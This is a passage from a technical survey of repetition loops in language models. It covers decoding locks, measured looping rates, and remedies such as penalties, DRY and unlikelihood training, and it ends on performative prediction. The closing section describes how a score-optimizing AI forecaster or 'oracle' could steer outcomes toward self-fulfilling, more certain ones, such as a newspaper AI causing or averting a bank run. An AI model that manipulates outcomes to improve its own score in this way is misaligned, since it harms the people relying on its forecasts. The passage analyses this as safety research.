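where numbering starts at zero, so Q_k belongs to the next copy. This holds for any decoding rule, including one that penalizes repetition. Nobody has to wait for a loop to happen in order to calculate it, because one pass through a text with the copies written out gives all the probabilities. In a check on one case, the formula gave 0.786 and actual sampling gave 0.789.

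Suppose a loop has ten tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.99 in every copy. Under pure sampling, the chance of one more copy is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, and the chance of ten more is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. When Q is the same for every copy, the expected number of further copies is

Q / (1 − Q) = 0.904 / 0.096 ≈ 9.5

With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, the same loop never ends. At each step, the loop's next token has a probability of 0.99, which is above p, so top-p removes all other tokens and raises that probability to 1. The expected number of further copies goes from about 9.5 to infinity, although the model's own probabilities haven't changed.

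Self-reinforcement makes Q rise from copy to copy, which lowers the chance of escape, 1 − Q_j. Under pure sampling, a loop can last forever only if these chances shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the chance of escape starts at 0.1 and halves with each copy, the product of all the Q_j is about 0.81, so about four out of five such loops would never end. If it is 0.1/j for the jth further copy, every loop ends eventually, but nearly a quarter would still be running after a million copies.

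If a model's input is limited to a fixed number of recent tokens, then once copies of the loop fill that input, further copies no longer change it. The chance of escape then stays constant and above zero, so the sum is infinite and the loop will end if generation continues for long enough.

### When a loop is locked

A position in a loop is locked if the decoding rule leaves the loop's next token as the only choice. Let q be the probability that the model gives this token and r the probability of its strongest rival. Chen and Wang prove that, leaving aside exact ties, a position is locked in these cases:

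| Decoding rule | Locked when |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | q > r |
| Top-p, with p above 0.5 | q ≥ p |
| Min-p, with ratio β | r < βq |
| Pure sampling, at any temperature above zero | never |

Under top-p, the loop's token reaches the required total alone if its probability, q, is at least p. Otherwise, the rule must include at least one other token. Top-k with k of 2 or more always keeps another token, so it can't by itself make the loop's token the only choice at a position.

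At the same position, min-p or top-p can remove every alternative to the loop's token while the other method keeps at least one. Suppose the loop's token has a probability of 0.60 and no other token has more than 0.05. Min-p with β = 0.1 removes every token below 0.06, which leaves only the loop's token, while top-p at 0.9 keeps many alternatives. If the loop's token instead has a probability of 0.905 and a single alternative has 0.095, top-p keeps only the loop's token, while min-p keeps both.

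A low temperature makes locks easier to reach if the software applies it before truncation. With a temperature of 0.7 and top-p at 0.9, a position is certain to lock once the model's own probability reaches 0.823. If truncation comes first, the temperature does not affect locking.

A loop can end at any unlocked position, so it is endless only if all of its positions stay locked in every later copy. To test for this, Chen and Wang gave each of their eleven models 150 spans of text, including sentences from Wikipedia and invented lines of dialogue, lists and code. They repeated each span 200 times, or fewer if the input limit required it, and counted it as locked if every position was locked in each of the last ten copies. The final column below gives the average chance that, under top-p, a loop with three copies already in the text would last until the end of the test.

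| Model | Locked, top-p 0.9 | Locked, min-p 0.1 | Locked, T = 0.7 then top-p 0.9 | Chance of lasting from three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 99% | 100% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 88% | 91% | 95% | 0.1% |
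| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 97% | 100% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 85% | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 99% | 100% | 47% |

Under top-p at 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the spans were locked at the end, compared with none under pure sampling. After 200 copies, Llama-3.2-3B typically still had about a 1 in 10 chance per copy of leaving the loop under pure sampling, which means about nine more copies on average. Under top-p, it could not leave 95 per cent of its loops.

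Gemma-2-9B locked 95 per cent of the spans, but a loop that had reached three copies had only about one chance in 800 of lasting until it locked (final column). It first has to survive the copies in which some positions are still open. In the median case, it took 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model, before every position in a sentence had a probability of at least 0.9. The chance is probably higher for loops that a model writes itself, because these tend to consist of more probable sentences, which reinforce themselves more strongly.

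### Endless in practice

A loop can also use up the whole token budget without being locked. Suppose a loop is 30 tokens long and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending at each copy. A budget of 3,000 tokens fits 100 copies, and the loop continues through all of them with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, the typical chance of escape was even smaller, about 1 in 6,300 per copy after 200 copies.

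Chen and Wang saw this when they let models generate freely. They asked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for structured output such as tables, lists and data files, with a limit of 3,000 new tokens. For each setting, they counted how many of 360 responses got stuck in a loop that ran to the limit.

| Sampling | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
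| Pure sampling at temperature 1 | 24 | 0 |

The recommended settings for both models also use a temperature of 0.6, so the modest difference between the first two rows shows the effect of truncation. Most of these loops would have reached the token limit without any locks, because the model gave the loop's tokens such a high probability. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 made a bigger difference, although 24 of Qwen3-4B's responses still looped to the token limit at temperature 1. Locks show that a decoding rule can make a loop endless, but a loop that would end after a million tokens is just as useless to someone waiting for a table.

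### Cycles and fixed points

Mahaut and Franzon define a cycle of length n as text in which, from some position T onward, every token equals the one n places later:

w_t = w_{t+n} for all t ≥ T

Greedy decoding in a Markov chain must either end or enter such a cycle, and the same argument seems to apply to language models. If a model's input is only the last W tokens and the vocabulary has V entries, there are Vᵂ possible inputs, so a text that never ends must eventually return to an earlier input and repeat from there. The same is true of any deterministic decoding rule that depends only on those W tokens.

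The short loops that people observe arise because different inputs, with three, four or five copies of a phrase, all lead to the same next token. They start too early to be explained by the finite number of possible inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and takes up to 1,024 of them as input, which allows roughly 10⁴⁸¹² different inputs. Deterministic decoding is guaranteed to cycle only within that many steps. Even if each input led to a randomly chosen next one, the first return would typically take about the square root of that number, or 10²⁴⁰⁶ steps. GPT-2 usually starts looping within 200 tokens, while its input is still growing and no complete input has occurred twice.

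Once copies of a loop fill the model's whole input, every further copy starts from the same input. If greedy decoding then produces one more complete copy, it will repeat that copy forever.

A fixed point is a state that leads back to itself. If the state is the model's recent input, a single token repeated forever is a fixed point, or a cycle of length one. Vera Zúñiga tested 17 models for such fixed points. The test starts with two random tokens, adds the model's most probable next token, drops the oldest of the three and repeats these steps. Zúñiga ran it from 96 random starts per model and counted how many ended with the model repeating one token forever.

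The study calls a model a funnel if at least 30 per cent of starts ended at such a token and at least 30 per cent ended at the same one. Eight of the 17 models were funnels, and they came from seven model families and five training collections, so the pattern is fairly common. Training data alone don't determine whether a model is a funnel. Pythia and GPT-Neo models are all transformers trained on the same collection, the Pile, but the Pythia models were funnels at all four sizes tested and the GPT-Neo models at none of three.

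Greedy paths in all four Pythia models most often ended at the line break, as did those in the two larger GPT-Neo models, for 54 and 59 per cent of starts. But a line break in Pythia usually led to another line break, while in GPT-Neo it nearly always led to something else. Where a greedy path leads therefore doesn't determine whether it stays there.

The census is weak evidence about loops in ordinary text. With a 16-token input, the fixed points disappeared in four of the six models tested. Adding nine tokens of prompt before the random start changed a model's classification. Vera Zúñiga also cautions that nobody has established how the measure relates to repetition in generated text. A two-token input gives a model almost nothing to copy, so the test leaves out most of what makes longer loops stable.

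### Text that never stops

A text can be endless without repeating itself. Suppose a model has only three tokens. At every step, "a" and "b" each have a probability of 0.46, and the end marker has 0.08. Under pure sampling the text always ends, after 11.5 letters on average. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only "a" and "b", because together they already reach 0.92. The end marker can then never be chosen, so the text is an endless random string of the two letters, even though no position is locked to one of them.

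Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that this can happen with all the common rules that exclude tokens: greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p. They call a model consistent if it gives endless texts a total probability of zero. A model is consistent if its end marker always has at least some fixed probability ξ, however small, because the chance that the text is still running after t tokens is then at most

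(1 − ξ)ᵗ

which approaches zero. This condition holds for networks whose internal values stay within fixed bounds, as they do with the normalization used in transformers.

A language model is consistent if it gives infinitely long texts a total probability of zero. It is possible to construct a consistent network in which the end marker is always the least probable token. A decoding rule that drops at least the lowest-ranked token at every step will never choose the end marker, so the text continues forever with probability 1. The rule therefore produces only texts that have zero probability under the model. This proves that such models exist, but not that real models behave this way.

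Experiments suggest that some generated texts would never end. Welleck and colleagues trained two older kinds of network on Wikipedia paragraphs and counted how many continuations reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. With greedy decoding, 12.35 per cent did so for one network and 1.53 per cent for the other. With pure sampling, none did. They also tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, after further training on Wikipedia, and 37.91 per cent of its greedy continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens. Some of these might have ended later, so this figure may overstate the share of endless texts.

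The direct remedy is to keep the end marker available. Welleck and colleagues modified top-k and top-p so that they never remove it, which guarantees that the text ends if the model is consistent. For greedy decoding, they changed the network so that the end marker's probability rises with every token until it becomes the most probable token. None of GPT-2's continuations then reached the length limit, but its perplexity on real text worsened from 20.92 to 27.25. Neither change prevents repetition, so the text can still loop until the end marker is selected.

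## Looping in current models and what reduces it

Small instruction-tuned models now rarely loop when they write prose, but they often do when they write tables, lists or data files. Chen and Wang gave two of them 12 prose-writing prompts, 15 times each, with the sampling settings that the developers recommend. Qwen3-4B never looped, and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7.2 per cent of its responses. On 24 prompts for structured output, Qwen3-4B looped in 20.8 per cent of its responses and Llama-3.1-8B in 16.1 per cent. Chen and Wang counted a response as looping if a span of at least four tokens occurred five or more times in a row and the repetitions covered at least 60 tokens in total.

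Looping rates for three other models on the structured prompts ranged from 1 per cent (Gemma-2-9B) to 34 per cent (Phi-4-mini). Larger models probably loop less. On a mixed set of prompts, Qwen3-4B looped in 15.6 per cent of responses and Qwen3.6-35B in 4.5 per cent, although these models differ in more than size. Structured text may be prone to loops because every record has the same field names and punctuation, so even a correct table contains repetition that makes further repetition more probable.

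### Reasoning models and long lists

Duan and colleagues call their 700 loop-provoking problems LoopBench, and they count two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop the model repeats digits, and in a statement loop it repeats sentences. Some of their results:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before instruction tuning | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 19.0% | 0.8% |
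| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Newer DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen3 8B | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, while statement loops were common only in openly released reasoning models. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude looped least, but they ran with their default settings, whereas the researchers chose the settings for the open models. Looping was much rarer on more ordinary tests. No model looped on more than 10 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems, far below the rates Pipis and colleagues found under greedy decoding.

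Statement loops seem to start before any sentence repeats. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of a response into 200 groups by the model's internal state at each one. The text began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording was still changing. Words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent then, and received an unusually large share of the model's attention. Once the sentences repeated exactly, the entropy dropped towards zero. The comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses doesn't establish that those words cause the loop, but it suggests that exact repetition is a late stage of a failure that began when the model ran out of useful steps.

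Models can also loop when asked for long factual lists. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied four models in Google's Gemma 4 family at a temperature of 0.7. They asked the smallest, E2B, to list the 88 constellations. In one response, the first 47 entries were mostly right, but the remaining 41 were all "Volans", though the numbering continued correctly. E2B looped in seven of eight attempts at this list. The largest model, with 31 billion parameters, looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* when its reasoning mode was on, and in none when it was off.

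There is less evidence about the largest models. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a bug report on Google's developer forum, a user describes endless reasoning loops in 3 to 5 per cent of requests when sending more than a hundred prompts at once. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents six Arabic-centered models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, describes a training stage to reduce loops. It notes that a single looping call can stall a whole task when a model works as an agent. All six models went through this stage, so its use on the largest one doesn't show how often that model looped.

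### What developers advise

The model card for DeepSeek's R1 recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends 0.6 for Qwen3's reasoning mode and advises against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning.

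Recommended temperatures for newer models from the same developers have also moved towards 1.0. Together AI, a company that hosts models, says DeepSeek recommends a temperature and top-p of 1.0 for V4 Pro, which amounts to pure sampling. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a user named PhilippeEiffel quotes the Qwen3.6-35B model card as recommending 1.0, along with a penalty on repeated tokens, for reasoning tasks even with the reasoning mode off. Two newer Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore any sampling settings that a user sends, according to Schmalbach's blog post on Google's migration guide.

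These warnings are good evidence that developers have seen low temperatures cause loops in their own models. They don't include how often this happens, though, and a developer may have other reasons for keeping the temperature fixed. Google, for instance, says it optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default setting.

### Raising the temperature

Changing the temperature alters only the decoding rule, not the model, so it can test whether decoding causes looping. Duan and colleagues found that more randomness made loops less frequent, but numerical loops persisted at a temperature of 1. Some of Qwen3-4B's loops also persisted at that temperature in Chen and Wang's tests. Low temperatures therefore cause some loops, while in others the model itself gives the repetition a very high probability.

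Frequent loops can hide the harm that a higher temperature does to test scores. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from Liquid AI, a company that develops small models, compares scores before and after training to reduce loops. Before this training, two small reasoning models scored better as the temperature rose. Afterwards, they scored best close to greedy decoding, and their scores fell as the temperature approached 1. For these models, at least, a high temperature seems to have helped mainly by preventing loops.

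In Chen and Wang's structured tasks, the effect of pure sampling depended on the model. Switching from the recommended settings to pure sampling reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced from 66.1 to 46.7 per cent, but raised Qwen3-4B's share from 34.0 to 40.1 per cent.

### Penalizing repeated tokens

The usual penalties lower a token's raw score if it has already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once, while a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each occurrence. Subtracting d from the raw score divides the token's odds relative to unpenalized tokens by eᵈ.

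Suppose the next token of a loop has a probability of 0.999 and all its competitors are new to the text. Its odds are 999 to 1. A presence penalty of 1.5 divides the odds by 4.48, which leaves a probability of 0.9955, so top-p at 0.9 still removes every alternative. A frequency penalty of 0.5 divides the odds by e⁵, or 148, after ten occurrences. This lowers the probability to 0.87, so top-p keeps at least one alternative.

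Chen and Wang's tests with repeated text fit this calculation. A presence penalty of 1 left at least 77 per cent of the test spans locked in ten of eleven models. A frequency penalty that counted tokens over the whole text left none locked at the end. We would expect this from self-reinforcement, because a fixed penalty can't offset a probability that keeps rising.

These penalties also lower the probability of tokens that the text needs. A frequency penalty of 0.1 cut the number of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that looped to the limit from 54 to 7, but it also cut the share of requested items that the model produced from 66.1 to 43.3 per cent. Lazaridis and colleagues tried a stronger version of another common penalty, which divides positive raw scores and multiplies negative ones. At a setting of 1.30, it ruined the code in 22 of 30 responses to one programming prompt. The model had used the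 command "writeln!" several times, and after the penalty made that token less likely, it produced the nonexistent command "writable!". The penalty also changed refusals to "I cannot help with thus".

The Qwen team suggests a presence penalty of up to 2 to reduce endless repetition, but warns that high values may cause the model to mix languages and perform slightly worse. For quantized models, which store their parameters at lower precision, it recommends 1.5. A mild penalty can still do more good than harm. When Chen and Wang applied the dividing penalty to Qwen3-4B at 1.1, the model produced 52.9 per cent of the requested items, its best result in any of their tests, although 22 of its 360 responses still looped until they reached the length limit.

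### Penalizing repeated sequences

A sampler called DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would continue a copy of earlier text. Suppose the last n tokens match an earlier passage, and the candidate token is the one that came next in that passage. DRY then subtracts

λ × bⁿ⁻ᵃ

from its raw score, provided n is at least a. With the usual settings (λ = 0.8, b = 1.75, a = 2), a match of three tokens costs 1.4 and a match of eight costs 23. Matching stops at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so that DRY doesn't penalize formatting.

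Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Without DRY, 12.4 per cent of new tokens extended a copy of four or more earlier tokens; with it, 6.5 per cent did. When they changed the scores equally often but without looking for matches, the rate was 12.1 per cent, so random disturbance doesn't explain DRY's effect. Forbidding every repeated sequence lowered the rate to 4.3 per cent, but in a test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model it also reduced accuracy in mathematics and general knowledge by more than ten points.

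They also tried contrastive decoding, which penalizes tokens that a smaller model favors. This should reduce looping if loops come from weaknesses that both models share, but the copying rate rose to 14.5 per cent, or 14.0 per cent after excluding a case where the two models were the same. The larger model may be better at copying, so that subtracting the smaller model's preferences raises the relative scores of copied tokens. This was one test of one contrastive method, so it doesn't rule out the others.

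Chen and Wang found that DRY works badly on structured output, the text that loops most, because it is full of newlines, colons and quotation marks, each of which ends the match. If a loop never has more than six tokens in a row without such a mark, the match can't exceed five tokens, and the penalty can't exceed 4.3 however long the loop runs. To test this, they inserted a colon at regular intervals into repeated sentences. With a colon after every six tokens, 61 per cent of the spans that top-p had locked stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2 per cent with a colon after every eight. When they used a semicolon, which doesn't interrupt the matching, none stayed locked.

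Their remedy is to count copies as well as measure their length. If the last 24 tokens have appeared before, the sampler counts how many times, c, the same token followed them. From the second time on, it subtracts 0.8 × 3ᶜ⁻², which gives 0.8, 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6 for c from two to five. They then generated 1,800 structured responses with five models:

| Added to the recommended settings | Responses with a loop | Loops that ran to the token limit |
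|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

The count term ends loops only after they have begun. Under DRY with the count term, the remaining loops stopped after a median of six repetitions in Qwen3-4B and five in Llama-3.1-8B. This is strong evidence that a high probability of copying sustains these loops, but it doesn't explain why the first copy appeared.

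DRY also has a cost in mathematics, where a derivation has to repeat the same expressions. Chen and Wang measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a harder set:

| Model and test | Recommended settings | With DRY | Change in points, count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −0.2 |
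| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −1.0 |

DRY lowered accuracy by between 2.5 and 14.2 points. In one problem, Qwen3-4B derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then wrote (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. Weidmann and colleagues had found almost no loss with a 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 92.1 per cent on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0 per cent with it. Their version searched only the last 1,024 tokens for matches, but when Chen and Wang tried the same limit, Qwen3-4B still lost 9.2 points on MATH-500. The larger model may have given the correct tokens enough probability for them to be chosen despite the penalty.

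### Training against repetition

A penalty during decoding leaves the model's probabilities as they were. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, tried to change the probabilities themselves. They added a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = −ln P(xₜ) − α × Σ ln(1 − P(c))

Here xₜ is the actual next word, and the sum runs over the earlier words c in the text, excluding xₜ. Both probabilities depend on the text so far. The added term is small when the model gives an earlier word little probability and grows quickly as that probability approaches 1. An earlier word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69α to the loss, and one with probability 0.99 adds 4.6α.

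This still uses real text, in which long loops hardly occur. In a second version, the model therefore wrote greedy continuations of 100 words during training, and the loss penalized every word that was part of a repeated sequence. The results for greedy decoding on Wikipedia text were:

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Penalty on real text | 28.3% | 26.91 |
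| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| *Human text* | 0.6% | |

When the two models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the one trained with both penalties to the ordinary one in 82 per cent of comparisons. When the ordinary model used top-p sampling instead, they preferred the model trained with penalties in 59 per cent, which wasn't statistically significant, though a small group of language researchers preferred it in 83 per cent.

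Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective is a primary cause of repetition. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because a loss that penalizes repetition should reduce it whatever the cause. It does show that models with almost the same perplexity can repeat themselves at very different rates. Perplexity is measured on text written by people, which almost never contains such loops. The penalty on text the model generated worked better for greedy decoding and took only 1,500 training updates.

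Liquid AI's method, Antidoom, is a more selective version of this idea. It lets the model generate loops, finds the first token of the first repetition, and trains the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives at that position. In one early model with 2.6 billion parameters, "the" started 11.4 per cent of the loops, "So" 4.5 per cent and "Wait" 2.6 per cent. Training reduced the share of responses with loops from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent. In Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, the share fell from 22.9 to 1 per cent. Too much of this training, however, created new loops.

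Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3.5-4B and checked whether the responses ended. On 400 new prompts, a version whose training was stopped early had no loops. But 113 of the 181 responses that had looped with the original model still ran to the token limit. Preventing the first exact repetition can therefore prevent a loop without making the response end. With Gemma 4 E4B, which yielded far fewer training examples, the method made no net difference.

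Training data can also matter, though few current comparisons isolate its effect. The newer DeepSeek-R1 distillation in the LoopBench table looped far less than the older one, but its starting model had also changed. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B's longest reasoning was often repetitive and came on tasks where the model did worst. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, which was trained differently with the same length limit, kept its reasoning short on easy tasks and used more tokens on hard mathematics. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to the data alone. Experiments that controlled the training text more closely, such as Guan and Huang's, remain better evidence.

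### Editing a few neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues changed Gemma 4's weights without further training. They ranked neurons by how much each one raised the probability of a loop's next token, changed the most promising ones, and checked whether complete responses still looped. In the E2B model, reversing the sign of a single neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 responses they had used to choose the edit. In the 31-billion-parameter model, they had to switch off 1,062 neurons.

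The effect was weaker on new tests. Across the four models, the final edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 responses, but all of these loops occurred on reworded versions of the original prompts. E2B's single-neuron edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 responses, and fewer responses reached a natural end. For the 26-billion-parameter model, the chosen edit did no better than random edits of the same size. The ranking of the neurons also changed from one looping response to another. A few neurons can help sustain particular loops, but the results don't suggest that a single circuit causes all of them.

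With a longer token limit, the two larger models often corrected themselves endlessly instead of looping exactly. In one response about *The Wire*, the 31-billion-parameter model wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly", then kept revising the same title. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the fact it needed, which no edit against repetition can supply.

The same limitation may apply to *LoopGuard* (2026), which removes the repeated text from the stored information that attention uses. It targets the process that sustains a loop, so a model that was stuck before the loop began may still be stuck after it ends.

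### Repetition that someone asked for

Some text should repeat, such as song refrains, table labels and exact copies that people ask for. Chen and Wang wrote 12 prompts that required repetition, such as copying a sentence eight times or putting the same chorus after each of four verses. With the recommended settings, Llama-3.1-8B completed 95 per cent of these tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 91 per cent. With DRY, they completed 10 and 12 per cent, and adding the count term made no difference.

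In another test, the models had to copy a fixed note into every record of a table or data file. They scored zero under DRY because they inserted extra spaces into later copies, which broke the match and avoided the penalty. On a stricter set of copying tasks, the count term alone did better than DRY. Qwen3-4B succeeded 76 times out of 160 with the count term alone, 29 times with DRY and 126 times with the recommended settings.

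Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY roughly halved the copying rate on prompts that call for refrains and repeated labels. They regard this reduction as moderate and note that forbidding repeated sequences removes more copying. But their measure counts every continued copy, wanted or not, so a lower rate on these prompts may mean that the model failed to do what the prompt asked.

A rule that looks only for repeated tokens can't distinguish a refrain from a loop, since both may consist of the same words. They differ in whether the request called for repetition and whether the text stops at the right point. A model can use the request when it computes its probabilities, so it can correctly give the fifth copy of a line a high probability if someone asked for eight. Training the model to avoid loops therefore has an advantage over penalizing repetition in its output, provided that the training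 includes examples where repetition is wanted.

### Conversations that converge on a theme

Text can also settle into a narrow pattern when no phrase repeats and decoding doesn't seek high likelihood. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes conversations between two copies of the model that had no task. The conversations usually turned to the nature of consciousness, and many then moved on to expressions of gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic calls this an "attractor state" and reports that it hadn't trained the model to behave this way.

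Random sampling doesn't prevent convergence of this kind. Suppose that a conversation has a 5 per cent chance of moving to a certain theme at each turn and, once there, a 1 per cent chance of leaving it. If it starts elsewhere, the chance that it is on the theme after 30 turns is

(0.05 / 0.06) × (1 − 0.94³⁰) ≈ 0.70

At every turn, the conversation is most likely to stay where it is. Greedy decoding of these probabilities would never reach the theme, but sampling usually does.

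These conversations therefore aren't examples of the likelihood trap, even though each copy responds to text the other has just produced. Penalties on repeated tokens or sequences would probably do little to stop them, because two speakers can stay on one theme while changing their wording. The observation also doesn't establish the cause, which may be the original training text, later training that shaped the model's character, or a tendency of each copy to agree with the other and go slightly further.

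## Predictors that influence the outcomes they are scored on

People sometimes use looping text to illustrate a broader claim about predictors. The claim is that if a predictor's outputs affect the outcomes it is scored on, and something selects those outputs for a high score, the predictor will tend to bring about outcomes that are easy to predict, whether or not anyone wants them. A looping language model looks like an example because its output becomes its input, and each token of the loop is nearly certain.

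The claim needs both assumptions. A forecaster with no effect on the outcome can raise the expected score only by being more accurate. A predictor can also affect the outcome without choosing its answer in order to do so. For example, when a navigation app names the fastest route, drivers then fill that road.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the problem to a debate that began in the 1920s about whether anyone can predict social events that react to the prediction. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to a public forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, comes true once announced. The problem has returned in AI safety because some researchers propose building "oracles", systems that only answer questions, hoping they would be safer than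 systems that act.

### Stable and optimal predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the subject its current form in machine learning. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that follows when people use the model, and ℓ for the loss. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss on the outcomes it causes:

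θ_opt minimizes, over θ, the average of ℓ(Z; θ) for Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that this one causes:

θ_st minimizes, over θ, the average of ℓ(Z; θ) for Z drawn from D(θ_st)

The stability condition compares models on the same outcomes, while the optimality condition compares them on the outcomes each one causes. Under the optimality condition, a model can therefore score better by causing outcomes that are easier to predict.

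A simplified version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example shows the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one. A forecaster announces a probability of heads, 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2θ. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). The stable forecast is 0.625, because announcing it makes the probability of heads exactly 0.625. The optimal forecast is 0.667, although the probability of heads is then only 0.633. This forecast is less accurate, but its average loss is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because it moves the odds further from even.

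Ordinary retraining leads to the stable forecast. If the forecaster first announces 0.5, the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Retraining changes the forecast to 0.6, which raises the frequency of heads to 62 per cent. The next forecast, 0.62, raises it to 62.4 per cent, and the forecasts converge to 0.625. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the outcomes respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small.

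When outcomes respond too strongly to predictions, there may be no stable forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If the forecast puts the probability of high case numbers above one half, the government imposes social distancing and cases stay low. Otherwise, the government does nothing and cases rise. No single probability can be right, but separate forecasts for each policy can be, because the effect of distancing doesn't depend on the prediction.

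Neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is also much easier to check. Checking stability requires looking only at the outcomes one model causes, while checking optimality requires comparing the outcomes of every possible model.

### Why the score favors certainty

The usual training loss for language models is the negative of the logarithmic score. If a forecaster reports probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the outcomes really have probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected score is

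S(p, q) = q₁ ln p₁ + … + qₙ ln pₙ

For any fixed q, reporting p = q gives the highest score. A rule with this property is called strictly proper, and it rewards honesty as long as the report doesn't change q.

With performative predictions, q depends on the report: q = f(p). At a fixed point f(p) = p, so the expected score becomes

S(p, p) = p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ = −H(p)

where H is the entropy. All fixed points are accurate, so accuracy can't decide between them. A predictor that chooses among them by score will pick the one with the lowest entropy, which is the one that makes the outcome most certain.

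Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the actual probability of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.02)(p − 0.50)(p − 0.95)

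The forecasts that come true are those for which the product is zero, namely 2, 50 and 95 per cent.

| Announced chance of a run | Entropy (nats) | Expected score | Retraining from a nearby forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.098 | −0.098 | Goes to 2% |
| 50% | 0.693 | −0.693 | Goes to 2% or 95% |
| 95% | 0.199 | −0.199 | Goes to 95% |

A predictor that chooses among these three by score announces 2 per cent, and the bank probably survives. It chooses 2 per cent only because that is closer to certainty than 95 per cent. If the outer fixed points were 5 and 98 per cent, the same predictor would announce 98 per cent and very probably cause a run. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the fixed points are at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, and 10 and 90 score equally well.

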